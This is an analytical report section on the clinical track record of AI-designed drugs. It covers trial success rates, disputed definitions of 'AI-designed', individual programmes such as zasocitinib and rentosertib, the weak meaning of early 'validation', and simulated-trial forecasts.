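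### When staged testing misses many flaws

The calculations in this section would apply to any process that screens candidates in stages. A low base rate makes such a process unreliable, and shared blind spots make it worse. The table shows the result of passing 1,000 candidates through the two tests from the start of the section, assuming that every sound candidate passes:

| | 500 of 1,000 are sound | 50 of 1,000 are sound |
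|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20 flawed candidates pass (4% of all that pass) | 38 pass (43%) |
| 15% of flawed candidates invisible to both tests | 76 pass (13%) | 145 pass (74%) |

Tests are likely to miss the same flaws if they resemble one another more than they resemble real use. They are also weaker if they measure only a stand-in for the result that matters. Several stand-ins can share the same weakness, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that a candidate is sound.

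Tests that last less than five years all miss a harm that takes five years to appear. Slow results also make tests hard to improve. A company developing cancer drugs may wait more than a decade to find out whether a new assay helped it choose better drugs, and by then it will probably have replaced the assay.

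## How AI-designed molecules have done in human trials

Since about 2015, a growing number of companies have used machine learning to decide which proteins to target and which molecules to make. Their drugs go through the same trials as other drugs, so we can compare their success rates with the industry's, though most are still in Phase I or II. Fierce Biotech's *Chugai drops only AI-assisted antibody from pipeline* reports that the FDA has not yet approved an entirely AI-designed drug.

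### What counts as AI-designed

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from data instead of following rules a person wrote. Drug developers use them for several tasks. In target discovery, the system searches genetic and tissue data for a protein that may help cause a disease. In molecule design, it generates structures or ranks existing ones by their predicted ability to bind, dissolve and avoid harming cells. In repurposing, it matches an existing drug to a new disease.

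Roland, who directs research on drug development at IQVIA, describes a group of AI-enabled programmes that the IQVIA Institute has checked. The largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. A smaller share used it to find the target, a handful did both, and a few used it to choose the disease or the patients.

Each use of AI could prevent a different kind of failure. Better molecule design should produce fewer drugs that poison the liver or never reach their target, but it can't help if the target plays no role in the disease. A repurposed drug has often been through Phase I already, so passing again is weak evidence that the software chose well.

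In the strictest sense, a drug is AI-designed only if a machine-learning system mainly generated or chose its structure. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib is hard to classify by this definition. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with Schrödinger's software, which simulates the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. The calculations are mostly based on physics, but Schrödinger also uses machine learning to extend them to far more molecules than it could simulate individually. People who count any heavily computational design as AI can call zasocitinib one of the most advanced AI drugs in the world, while those who require a learning system to have chosen the structure can exclude it. AI did not discover the drug's target, a protein called TYK2. In 2022, the FDA approved another psoriasis pill that blocks the same protein.

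Companies have a financial reason to prefer the broad definition. According to Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*, biotechs that had used AI from the start raised money in 2024 at a median valuation of $78 million, compared with $40 million for the industry as a whole. When a drug fails, the incentive reverses. After the company Chugai dropped its only AI-assisted antibody, it stressed that the underlying technology could still be used for all its antibody projects. If companies advertise AI's role in their successes and play it down in their failures, the success rate of "AI drugs" will look higher than it is.

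*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that companies apply the label "AI-designed" to everything from a drug whose first promising structure came from AI to one where AI was involved throughout discovery. Much of the information on how these drugs fared comes from the companies rather than independent registries.

The label "AI-designed" may soon stop being useful for comparisons. In CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic* (2026), seven large drug companies describe using AI to design molecules, rank them and look for safety risks, and an AstraZeneca executive says the company uses it in every part of research and development. If that becomes normal, there will be no comparison group of new drugs developed without AI.

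### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first systematic count in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (2024). They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotechs, companies founded around the technology, and found 75 molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Their broad definition included repurposed drugs, vaccines, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had found.

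By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase I, and Jayatunga and colleagues judged 21 of them (87.5%) successful. Ten had completed Phase II, and four (40%) were successful, as *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* recounts. The 95% confidence intervals, which are not in the study, are 68% to 97% for Phase I and 12% to 74% for Phase II. AI drugs could therefore be much worse than other drugs in Phase II, or more than twice as good.

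Jayatunga and colleagues compared the Phase I result with a historical success rate of 40% to 65%. That is a very wide range for an industry average, and it closely matches the two answers that Wong and colleagues got from a single database, 38.8% and 66.4%. Much of the range may therefore come from differences in counting, and the size of AI's advantage depends on which method we choose. The table shows how often a group of 24 ordinary drugs would produce at least 21 successes by luck:

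| Ordinary Phase I success rate | Source | Chance of 21 or more successes in 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 38.8% | Wong and colleagues, recorded trials only | about 1 in a million |
| 52.0% | BIO | 0.03% |
| 66.4% | Wong and colleagues, with inferred passes | 1.9% |
| 75.8% | Same, main disease for each drug | 13% |

The bottom row may be the fairest comparison, because Jayatunga and colleagues counted each molecule once, even if its developer tried it in several diseases. But the 75.8% includes many Phase I trials that may never have happened, so it is probably too high. AI-designed drugs probably had some advantage in Phase I, but it could easily have been much smaller than the gap between 87.5% and 52%.

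The sample also included repurposed drugs, which have an easy path through Phase I. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of the study, says that repurposed molecules dominated the AI pipeline before 2020. Drugs that entered trials early had the most time to finish by 2023, so repurposed drugs may well be overrepresented among the 24. However, about half the molecules in Phases I and II were cancer drugs, which could have lowered the success rate, since cancer programmes usually succeed less often than others.

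The Phase I success rate also depends on how success is defined. Sumitomo's DSP-1181, one of the first AI-designed molecules to enter trials, had a good safety profile in Phase I, but development then stopped, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. BIO would count that as a failure because the drug never moved on to Phase II, but someone judging only the trial's results could count it as a success. Jayatunga and colleagues found that business decisions were behind many of the Phase I failures and several of the Phase II ones, so the choice of definition can matter a lot in such a small sample.

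In December 2025 PitchBook, a company that sells data to investors, used these 34 results to project that AI would raise the likelihood of approval from 7.9% to 17.7%. Its *2026 Healthcare Outlook* (Wright, DeGagne and colleagues, 2025) reaches 17.7% by multiplying success rates of 80% for phase I, 40% for phase II, 60% for phase III and 92% for regulatory review. The 80% and 40% come from Jayatunga and colleagues. The text describes the 40% as in line with historical averages, but the table beside it compares the 40% with BIO's 29%, which makes it a large improvement. Without that improvement and the small ones assumed for the later stages, the projection would be 12.1%.

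BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* then attributed the same rates to PitchBook's own early analysis. A reader of all three could easily think that three groups had independently found the same result. If AI made no difference and the true Phase II success rate were 29%, a group of ten drugs would still have at least four successes nearly a third of the time.

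### Newer figures

The IQVIA Institute made a better comparison, between AI-enabled programmes at small, young drug companies and programmes at similar companies that did not use AI. Roland reports that 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a substantially higher rate than their peers. In Phase II they did about as well as their peers, and too few had finished Phase III to analyse.

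Comparing companies of the same type with the same method avoids most of the problems with the historical baseline. IQVIA also verified that each programme had used AI. These restrictions leave a small sample, as Roland acknowledges. If 40 programmes had finished Phase I, for example, the 95% confidence interval around 75% would run from 59% to 87%.

Money may explain some of the advantage. A programme counts as passing Phase I only if its owner pays for a Phase II trial, and small companies often can't. Investors have valued AI-native companies at nearly twice the usual price, so these companies may be able to continue developing drugs that a poorer company would have to abandon. Matching companies by size doesn't necessarily remove this difference.

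Roland argues that if AI were simply pushing weak candidates through Phase I, their success rate in Phase II would fall, and it hasn't. The reasoning is correct, but the fall could be too small to detect. At BIO's rates, 520 of 1,000 programmes pass Phase I, and 150 of those pass Phase II. Suppose AI raises the number passing Phase I to 750, and all 230 extra candidates are flawed. By the earlier estimate, Phase II passes about 16% of flawed candidates, or about 37 of the 230. The Phase II success rate would then drop only from 28.9% to about 25%.

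Researchers would need about 2,000 programmes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. In March 2026 a team counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in clinical testing, at 69 companies, according to CNA. The count had been about 117 eight months earlier, so a sample of 2,000 is many years away.

In November 2026, the financial news site PYMNTS reported that AI-native biotechs advance 45% of their drugs from Phase II, compared with 29% for the whole industry, but added that the clinical data were limited. It is unclear how many drugs the 45% is based on. One more success would have raised the 2023 count from 4 of 10 to 5 of 11, which is also 45%, though this may be a coincidence. The 95% confidence interval around 45% would exclude 29% only if at least about 40 drugs had finished Phase II.

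The 45% may be consistent with IQVIA's finding of no advantage in Phase II, because the comparison groups differ. The 29% is probably BIO's rate, which counts every disease in which large and small companies try a drug. Small companies often have only a few drugs and concentrate on the best use for each. Wong and colleagues found that counting only each drug's main disease raised the Phase II rate from 48.6% to 55.9%. If small companies without AI also advance about 45% of their drugs, both reports are right, and AI doesn't explain the gap between 45% and 29%. IQVIA's comparison deserves more weight, since it was designed to rule out such explanations.

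Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, says that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials (City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part*). He has a financial reason to claim otherwise, since his company earned $106.3 million in the first half of 2026, mostly from licensing and partnerships. Waqas Haque, who helped compile the count of 129 candidates, told CNA that he doesn't know whether AI drugs will be more successful.

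A harsher 2026 paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that paper's main finding, that AI has become good at identifying candidates but has done little to prove that they will work in patients.

### Why Phase I might improve and Phase II might not

The simplest explanation is that AI has become good at chemistry. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* says that Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II tests the choice of target. A program can learn to design molecules with suitable properties from laboratory data on thousands of others, but it has far fewer examples of targets that did or didn't work in people. A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's account of an industry panel, also says that progress is clearest in chemistry and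 that biological models still perform poorly on problems unlike their training data.

But the companies may also have picked easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on established biology and use kinds of chemistry less likely to cause trouble in Phase I. A company that makes a slightly better version of a familiar molecule already knows much of what can go wrong, so it would probably do well in Phase I without AI.

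This argument doesn't easily explain why IQVIA found no advantage in Phase II, where familiar targets should also help. If other drugs have already shown that blocking a protein treats a disease, the next drug that blocks it should be unusually likely to work. Perhaps scientists knew these targets well in the laboratory but had never shown that they mattered in patients. Competition may also have contributed, since companies sometimes drop a drug that works if several rivals are ahead of it.

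Wright and colleagues offer a different explanation for the Phase I results, that AI selects better targets. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because better targets might avoid some harmful side effects but should mostly help in Phase II, where AI-designed molecules have shown no improvement. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support for a target generally made the least difference in Phase I.

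Researchers could compare AI-designed and conventional molecules aimed at the same target to see whether any success comes from better design or easier problems. That will take years because so few AI-designed drugs are in trials.

### What a better Phase I is worth

Suppose that the Phase I advantage is real and that everything after Phase I stays the same. At BIO's rates, a programme that passes Phase I has a 15.1% chance of approval (0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906). Multiplying this by the Phase I success rate gives the likelihood of approval. The table also shows how many programmes have to enter each phase for every drug approved, and includes the 45% Phase II rate for comparison:

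| Phase I success | Phase II success | Likelihood of approval | Phase I programmes per approval | Phase II programmes per approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 28.9% | 7.9% | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| 75% | 28.9% | 11.4% | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| 87.5% | 28.9% | 13.2% | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 52% | 45% | 12.3% | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 75% | 45% | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Raising the Phase I success rate from 52% to 75% would increase the likelihood of approval by nearly half. But even if every drug passed Phase I, about 85% would still fail later. Raising the Phase II success rate to 45% would help slightly more than raising the Phase I rate to 75%.

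With a 75% success rate in Phase I, a company needs about four fewer Phase I programmes for each approved drug. It still needs as many Phase II and Phase III programmes, which are more expensive, so the savings are smaller than you would expect from the higher success rate.

The table assumes that the extra candidates passing Phase I are as good as the rest. If they are all flawed, as in the example above, the likelihood of approval stays at 7.9%, and each approved drug takes 9.5 Phase II programmes instead of 6.6. Development would then cost more, despite the rise in Phase I success to 75%. The real effect is probably somewhere between these two cases. Some drugs that once failed Phase I because the body cleared them too quickly would have worked if they had lasted longer, and AI may now be helping drugs like these pass. Others would have failed in Phase II anyway.

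Drug companies also report that AI saves time. Novo Nordisk told CNA that it now needs about three rounds of designing and testing a molecule instead of eight, and that each round takes four weeks instead of eight. That would cut the total from 64 weeks to 12. This is a real benefit, but getting a drug to patients a year sooner does not remove its flaws.

### Drugs that stopped

A list of well-known failures shows what has gone wrong, but it can't give us a failure rate because reporters follow some drugs much more closely than others.

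BenevolentAI, a London company that uses machine learning to find drug targets, developed BEN-2293 as a skin treatment for eczema. In a Phase IIa trial that reported in 2023, patients tolerated the drug well, but it missed its goals for reducing itching and inflammation. Safety is the main goal of many Phase IIa trials, so a trial like this can be reported as having met its main goal. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical failures, links the missed goals to staff cuts at the company. BenevolentAI restructured in December 2024 and left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025).

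Researchers picked out Recursion's REC-994, an existing compound, by testing many known substances on diseased cells. The company tried it against a rare condition in which clusters of weak blood vessels form in the brain, but dropped it in May 2025 along with two other programmes. Accounts of the reason differ. Fortune attributes the decision to cost-cutting after a merger with Exscientia, another AI drug company. A Recursion spokesperson called it "data-driven" and a planned result of the merger. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports limited efficacy. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, notes a positive signal earlier in Phase II. These accounts are compatible if the early signal faded and the merged company decided to spend its money elsewhere. The decision could be classed as either scientific or commercial, as with the cancer drug Thymitaq.

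Exscientia had already stopped developing a drug that blocks a protein called the A2A receptor, after a competitor's data suggested that blocking the receptor had limited effect, though Exscientia's molecule may still have been excellent.

Verge Genomics used machine learning on data from human tissue to find a target for ALS. The resulting drug, VRG50635, did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Human data should help companies avoid targets that matter only in mice, but tissue from people who already have a disease reflects both its causes and its consequences, and the two are easy to confuse. It is unknown whether that happened with VRG50635.

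Schrödinger designed SGR-2921 to treat an aggressive leukaemia by blocking a protein that cells need to copy their DNA. The company ended development in August 2025, after two patients died in Phase I and it concluded that the drug had contributed to their deaths. SGR-2921 came largely from physics-based software, as did the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, so if zasocitinib counts as an AI success, SGR-2921 should count as an AI failure. It shows that a carefully designed molecule can still be dangerous, though one case doesn't refute the higher Phase I success rate.

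### Drugs that are still going

Zasocitinib is much further along. In December 2025 Takeda announced that the pill had cleared patients' skin better than both a placebo and apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two Phase III trials. The FDA's decision is due in early 2027. If the agency approves it, companies will probably present it as the first AI-designed drug on the market. The trials are good evidence that the molecule works, but weak evidence that computers can predict which drugs will help patients, because the earlier TYK2 drug had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis, which was the hardest thing to predict.

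Primack and Rychlewski give another late-stage example that is hard to classify. In a Phase III trial by Moderna and Merck, AI chooses the tumour targets for each patient's treatment, which doctors combine with an existing cancer drug. The companies have announced that the trial met its goals. AI is part of this product, but choosing targets for one patient at a time is a different task from designing a single molecule for everyone.

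Other programmes are at earlier stages. Recursion's REC-4881 reduced the number and size of intestinal growths by 43% to 53% in people with an inherited condition that often leads to cancer, according to IntuitionLabs. The trial had no placebo group, so those figures need confirmation. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug company, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not given a drug to any patients by the middle of the year. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved his target for starting trials from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

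Insilico's rentosertib is the best test so far of AI in both roles. The company says AI found its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, describes it as the first drug with an AI-found target and an AI-designed molecule to complete a Phase IIa trial. Insilico took 18 months to go from target to candidate, compared with the usual three or four years.

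*Redefining drug discovery* reports that the Phase IIa trial had 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Researchers divided them among three dosing schedules and a placebo, with about 18 people in each group. The trial's main goal was to test safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease gets worse.

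Insilico's team reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025 that, after 12 weeks, forced vital capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. In its first press release, in November 2024, the company had reported a fall of 62.3 mL on placebo, which would make the gap between the groups 161 mL instead of 119 mL.

Even the smaller gap is uncertain, though it would be impressive if later trials confirmed it. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. Together they imply that the difference lies roughly between slightly below zero and nearly 250 mL, so the benefit could be very large or absent. The gap also comes from the best of three dosing schedules, so some of it is probably luck, as with lithium's first ALS trial.

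Insilico began dosing patients in a Phase III trial in September 2026. City News Service reports that the company plans to treat 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks. The main measure is the decline in forced vital capacity. If half the patients receive a placebo and results vary as much as in Phase IIa, the trial has a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about 65 mL between the groups. Results will probably vary more over a full year, so the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect may be closer to 100 mL. The trial should run until the end of 2029.

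## What a passed early assay says about an AI-designed molecule

The 129 AI-enabled candidates in human trials are a small part of what AI systems have produced. Many more have passed only a laboratory test, and developers or reporters often call them "validated".

The word "validated" has no fixed meaning in early drug discovery. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers only uses that affect regulatory decisions and leaves out early discovery, as Singh notes in *AI in Drug Discovery*. A developer can therefore call a molecule validated after a trial in volunteers or after a computer calculation.

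### Five meanings of "validated"

The table runs from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What "validated" refers to | What researchers have seen | Flaws still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted binding | A program calculates that the molecule should fit the target | All of them, including that the molecule doesn't bind |
| Measured binding | The molecule sticks to the target in an assay | It can't enter cells, the body destroys it, it damages organs, or the target plays no part in the disease |
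| Effect in cells | The molecule changes something in living cells | The body destroys it, it damages organs, or the change doesn't help patients |
| Effect in animals | Animals with an imitation of the disease improve | It harms people but not animals, or the human disease has a different cause |
| Tolerated in people | People take the drug for a short time without serious harm | It doesn't work, or it causes harms too rare or too slow to have appeared |

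Predicted binding is the easiest of these claims to make. AI can search many billions of molecules for ones that seem to fit a protein, but a speaker on Science Friday called this "only the very first step". The predictions are also improving unevenly. Singh reports that new models were 50% more accurate than traditional methods on standard benchmarks for drug-like molecules, but did not significantly beat older methods in competitions.

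Measured binding is evidence about a molecule, but molecules that bind are common. Public databases list more than a million that bind to a protein and affect it, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, takes this comparison from a critique he co-wrote in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. The ratio isn't a failure rate, because companies never tried to develop most of those molecules, but it does suggest that finding another molecule that binds is rarely the main obstacle to producing a drug.

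Even the strongest claim in the table leaves a lot of doubt, since about 85% of programmes that pass Phase I still fail.

People may have taken a repurposed drug safely for years to treat one disease, while the only evidence that it helps with another comes from tests on cells. Its safety record makes a trial easier to start but doesn't make the drug more likely to work against the second disease.

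### A cancer drug chosen by a language model

In October 2025 Google and Yale University released C2S-Scale, a 27-billion-parameter AI model trained on text and data about individual cells. Azizi and Perozzi (2025) announced it for Google in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*.

The researchers used the model to look for a drug that would help the immune system notice tumours. Immune cells inspect antigens, the protein fragments that cells display on their surface, but many tumours display too few. They wanted a drug that would increase the display only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model picked silmitasertib, an existing drug.

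They then tested the prediction on human cells of a kind that the model had not seen in training. AI Singapore's *Google's Gemma AI model helps discover new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025), a repost of Google's text, gives the results:

| Treatment | Effect on antigen display |
|---|---|
| Silmitasertib alone | None |
| Low-dose interferon alone | Modest increase |
| Both | Increase of roughly 50% |

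The researchers saw the effect several times. The experiment was well designed because it also tested each of the two treatments alone, which showed that the effect depends on the combination. A prediction this specific is unlikely to be right by luck, so the result is decent evidence that the model had learned something about cells.

The 50% increase in antigen display is much weaker evidence for a cancer treatment. Antigen display is a stand-in for the outcome that matters, whether immune cells destroy the tumour. The increase might be too small to make a difference, and the cells were tested in a dish, without a surrounding tumour or a body to break down the drug. In the ranking above, the combination has reached "effect in cells".

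Google's own claim was fairly careful. eWeek's *Google's Gemma Model Helps Uncover Promising Cancer Therapy Pathway* quotes Azizi and Perozzi saying they had confirmed the model's prediction "with experimental validation in living cells". That is accurate, since the prediction was about antigen display. DHInsights (2025) also kept close to the evidence, describing a potential method and noting that the study was a preprint, which other scientists had not yet reviewed for a journal. But Neowin's *Google's new AI model discovers a game-changing way to treat cancer* presented a change on the surface of cells as a treatment.

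Outsiders also can't work out how often the model is right from a single confirmed prediction. They would need to know how many of its other suggestions the researchers tested and how many of those failed.

### An eye drug, new antibodies and a virtual company

A second repurposed drug is ripasudil, a glaucoma treatment. Robin, an AI system introduced in a *Nature* study in May 2026, proposed it for dry age-related macular degeneration. *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a report from the US think tank ITIF, calls the disease the leading cause of blindness in the developed world and describes Robin's work as a proof of concept.

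Glaucoma patients' experience with ripasudil is useful evidence that eyes tolerate it. But they take it as eye drops to lower the pressure inside the eye, while macular degeneration damages the retina, at the back of the eye. A trial would have to show that enough of the drug reaches the retina and that it slows vision loss, which usually happens over years.

The antibody results announced in 2025 are based on measured binding. Researchers used AI to design antibodies for dozens of proteins without giving it examples of antibodies that already bind to them. Singh reports that they made only 20 candidates per protein and that 16–20% were hits, a 100-fold improvement on existing methods. This is an average of three or four hits per protein. At a hundredth of that rate, they would have needed 500 or more candidates to find one.

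This is impressive engineering and could save months of laboratory work. But an antibody that binds the right protein may still fail to block it, or may provoke a dangerous immune reaction, as TGN1412 did. Singh writes that the new antibodies are years away from clinical validation.

The weakest claim of the four about a particular drug came from Stanford University's "virtual biotech", which researchers described in *Science* in September 2026. It consists of about 37,000 AI agents, programs that each carry out part of a task. Using only information from before January 2025, the agents proposed treating lung cancer with an antibody that carries a poison to cells displaying a protein called B7-H3. In August 2025 a drug company's treatment of the same kind became public, and it later received a breakthrough designation, which the FDA gives to promising drugs for serious diseases. According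 to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, the Stanford team called this independent validation.

Agreement with a drug company is some evidence that the idea is sensible, but not that the treatment works. The agents also may not have reached the idea independently. A breakthrough designation requires early results from patients, so the company almost certainly began its work years earlier, and the agents could have read about that work or about similar drugs. The team says its findings still need laboratory and clinical testing.

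Drug companies seem to know that an early result is weak evidence. Singh reports that several AI partnerships announced at $5 billion or more paid only 2% upfront, or about $100 million for a $5 billion deal. The rest depends on candidates reaching later milestones. Companies often structure deals for conventional drugs similarly, so the small upfront share doesn't reflect a special distrust of AI.

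### Testing 100 times as many molecules

AI companies often advertise how many molecules they can test. Suppose one candidate in 200 is sound, and an early assay passes 80% of the sound candidates and 5% of the flawed ones. Hingorani and colleagues used the same numbers in their model of target selection. One company tests 1,000 candidates, and another uses AI to test 100,000:

| | 1,000 tested | 100,000 tested |
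|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates | 5 | 500 |
| Sound candidates that pass | 4 | 400 |
| Flawed candidates that pass | 50 | 4,975 |
| Sound share of those that pass | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The second company has 100 times as many sound candidates and 100 times as many flawed ones, but it can't tell them apart. Either company has to put about 13 candidates through further testing for each sound one. If the second company can afford to develop only 50, about four will be sound, the same as at the first company.

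The larger company could instead raise the pass mark to keep only the best-scoring candidates. In Scannell and Bosley's model, that helps a lot if the assay predicts patients' results well and very little if it doesn't.

Here is how other changes would affect the result:

| Change | Sound share of those that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Assay passes every sound candidate | 9.1% |
| Twice as many candidates are sound (1%) | 13.9% |
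| Assay passes half as many flawed candidates (2.5%) | 13.9% |
| 5.9% of candidates are sound | 50% |
| Assay passes 0.4% of flawed candidates | 50% |

A company has to improve either the base rate or the miss rate about 12-fold for a molecule that passes the assay to have a 50% chance of succeeding.

A more precise binding assay may not be able to reach a miss rate of 0.4%. Some flawed candidates bind well to a target that plays no part in the disease, and a binding assay is supposed to pass them. If they make up more than 0.4% of flawed candidates, no binding assay can reach that rate, however precise.

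A second test with the same error rates would raise the share of passing candidates that are sound from 7% to 56% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If 3% of flawed candidates had a flaw that neither test could detect, the share would rise to only about 10%.

### Better targets and earlier warnings

AI could improve the base rate by helping scientists choose targets. GSK, a drug company, is developing Phenformer, software that learns from people's genomes how genes contribute to disease, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*. If AI raised the base rate in the example 2.6-fold, matching the advantage that programmes with genetic support have in trials, the sound share would rise from 7% to 17%.

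Stanford's agents catalogued about 50,000 clinical trials in less than a week and found another possible guide to good targets. Some targets are concentrated in one type of cell and have genes that behave like an on-off switch rather than a dimmer. Drugs aimed at these targets were 48% more likely to reach the market and had 32% fewer adverse events than drugs aimed at broader ones. This finding could be useful because it comes from results in patients. But the agents searched old trials for features associated with success, and such a search can turn up patterns that don't hold for new drugs. Even if this pattern holds, raising the base rate by 48% would increase the sound share in the example to only about 11%.

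AI could also lower the miss rate by finding flaws earlier. Software can estimate whether a molecule will dissolve or be toxic before chemists make it. Hindustan Times cites industry reports that AI has cut preclinical work from 3–5 years to 12–18 months. The time saved would be more useful if companies spent some of it on tests they used to skip.

However, a system that generates many molecules and keeps the top scorers will also find some that score well because of flaws in the assay. As the system searches harder for high scores, a pass becomes weaker evidence that the molecule will help patients.

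### The August 2026 critique

A team led by Andreas Bender, which included Jack Scannell and Shaywitz, argues in the *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* critique that most AI work is aimed at the wrong part of the problem. They compared the effects of equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates across drug development, and found that improving clinical success, especially around Phase II, would help most. Yet much AI work goes into finding molecules that bind, because chemists have plenty of data on binding.

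McKinsey reports that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, and that companies are spending the money where the technology already works best, particularly on molecule design.

The critique also warns that more data may not solve the problem. Tests of the same cells at the same drug concentration can give different results in two laboratories, so combining their data can lead a model to wrong predictions.

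A model can also make correct predictions for a bad reason. The supplement to the critique, *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), describes how researchers compared bitter and non-bitter compounds to find the chemical features that distinguish them. The top features were pieces of sugar rings. Many natural products are bitter and also carry sugars, so the analysis had mostly picked up a peculiarity of the collection rather than the cause of bitterness. The mistake is easy to notice here because people know sugar as sweet, but similar mistakes in drug data are much harder to spot.

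For this reason, Bender's team distinguishes between validating a model and validating the process that uses it. Two models can have the same overall accuracy even if one is better at finding the few molecules worth developing and the other at rejecting bad ones. A model should be judged by whether it helps scientists make better decisions about real projects. C2S-Scale's prediction about silmitasertib helps validate the model, but it does not yet validate a process for finding cancer drugs.

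Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, makes a related argument in an essay that Shaywitz discusses. She thinks AI is getting good at making keys, "but they are often keys for the wrong locks." Her company sells an approach based on measuring more human biology, so she has an interest in this diagnosis, but many drugs do crowd around a few targets. In 2024 about a quarter of all drug-target pairings involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply.

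The critique is convincing about early assays but less convincing about AI's effect on patients, because too few AI-designed drugs have finished late-stage trials for anyone to know that effect. The team's proposed remedy is to start with the results that matter to patients and then find laboratory measurements that predict them. This is slow, because checking each measurement takes results from many drugs. A company that pays for this work may help its competitors as much as itself, so Shaywitz suggests that foundations and public funders may have to contribute.

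### Simulated trials

Some companies want to add a simulated trial that predicts whether a drug will work before real patients take it. A simulation can take a month or less, compared with years for a real trial. It is appealing because it directly targets lack of efficacy, the flaw that early assays are worst at finding.

The best-known recent forecasts come from BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up founded in 2024. According to the Reuters report carried by KSL, it uses DNA sequencing to simulate bodies that match a trial's entry criteria and tests a model of the drug on them. In July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several high-profile trials that had not yet reported results. By October, five of six had proved correct. It had also predicted that Biogen's antibody litifilimab would fail in systemic lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks organs throughout the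 body. Biogen (2026) announced in December that both Phase III trials had missed their main goal.

| Drug | Forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran (Novartis) | Failure | Yes |
| Melanoma vaccine (Moderna and Merck) | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease (AstraZeneca and Ionis) | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease (Novo Nordisk) | Failure of the first trial | Yes |
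| Pneumococcal vaccine (Vaxcyte) | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen (Novartis) | Success | No |
| Litifilimab in systemic lupus (Biogen) | Failure | Yes |

Giving the forecasts to a news agency in advance was a good decision, because the company couldn't quietly leave out the wrong ones. But the forecasts covered only seven drugs, so the 95% confidence interval for six correct forecasts runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

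If Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure, someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about five of the seven, one fewer than BioinvestGPT. We would need about 90 forecasts to show that a forecaster is right 80% of the time rather than the two thirds that always predicting failure might achieve.

A correct forecast is also more impressive when the result is unexpected. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biogen's litifilimab sparkles in midphase lupus trial, raising hopes for pivotal readout*, analysts at William Blair already thought in March 2026 that litifilimab was less likely to succeed in systemic lupus than in cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin. BioSpace's *Biogen's lupus bet offers mixed results* quotes analysts at Stifel calling the systemic disease "a very tough indication". Predicting failure there took little insight. Novartis's shares fell 11% on the del-desiran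 news, so investors had clearly expected something better, which makes that forecast more impressive.

Litifilimab also succeeded in a Phase III trial in cutaneous lupus. Forecasting both trials would have been a stricter test, since a program that simply predicts failure for difficult diseases could get the systemic lupus result right and the cutaneous one wrong. Before the results came out, Biogen's Diana Gallagher pointed out that regulators have approved only two biologic drugs for lupus, so algorithms that rely on past results may be prone to predict failure.

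The simulation passed both drugs that succeeded and one of the five that didn't, an observed miss rate of 20%. If that were the true rate, and the simulation's mistakes were independent of the assay's, adding the simulation to the example above would raise the sound share from 7% to 29%. But the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 1% to 72%.

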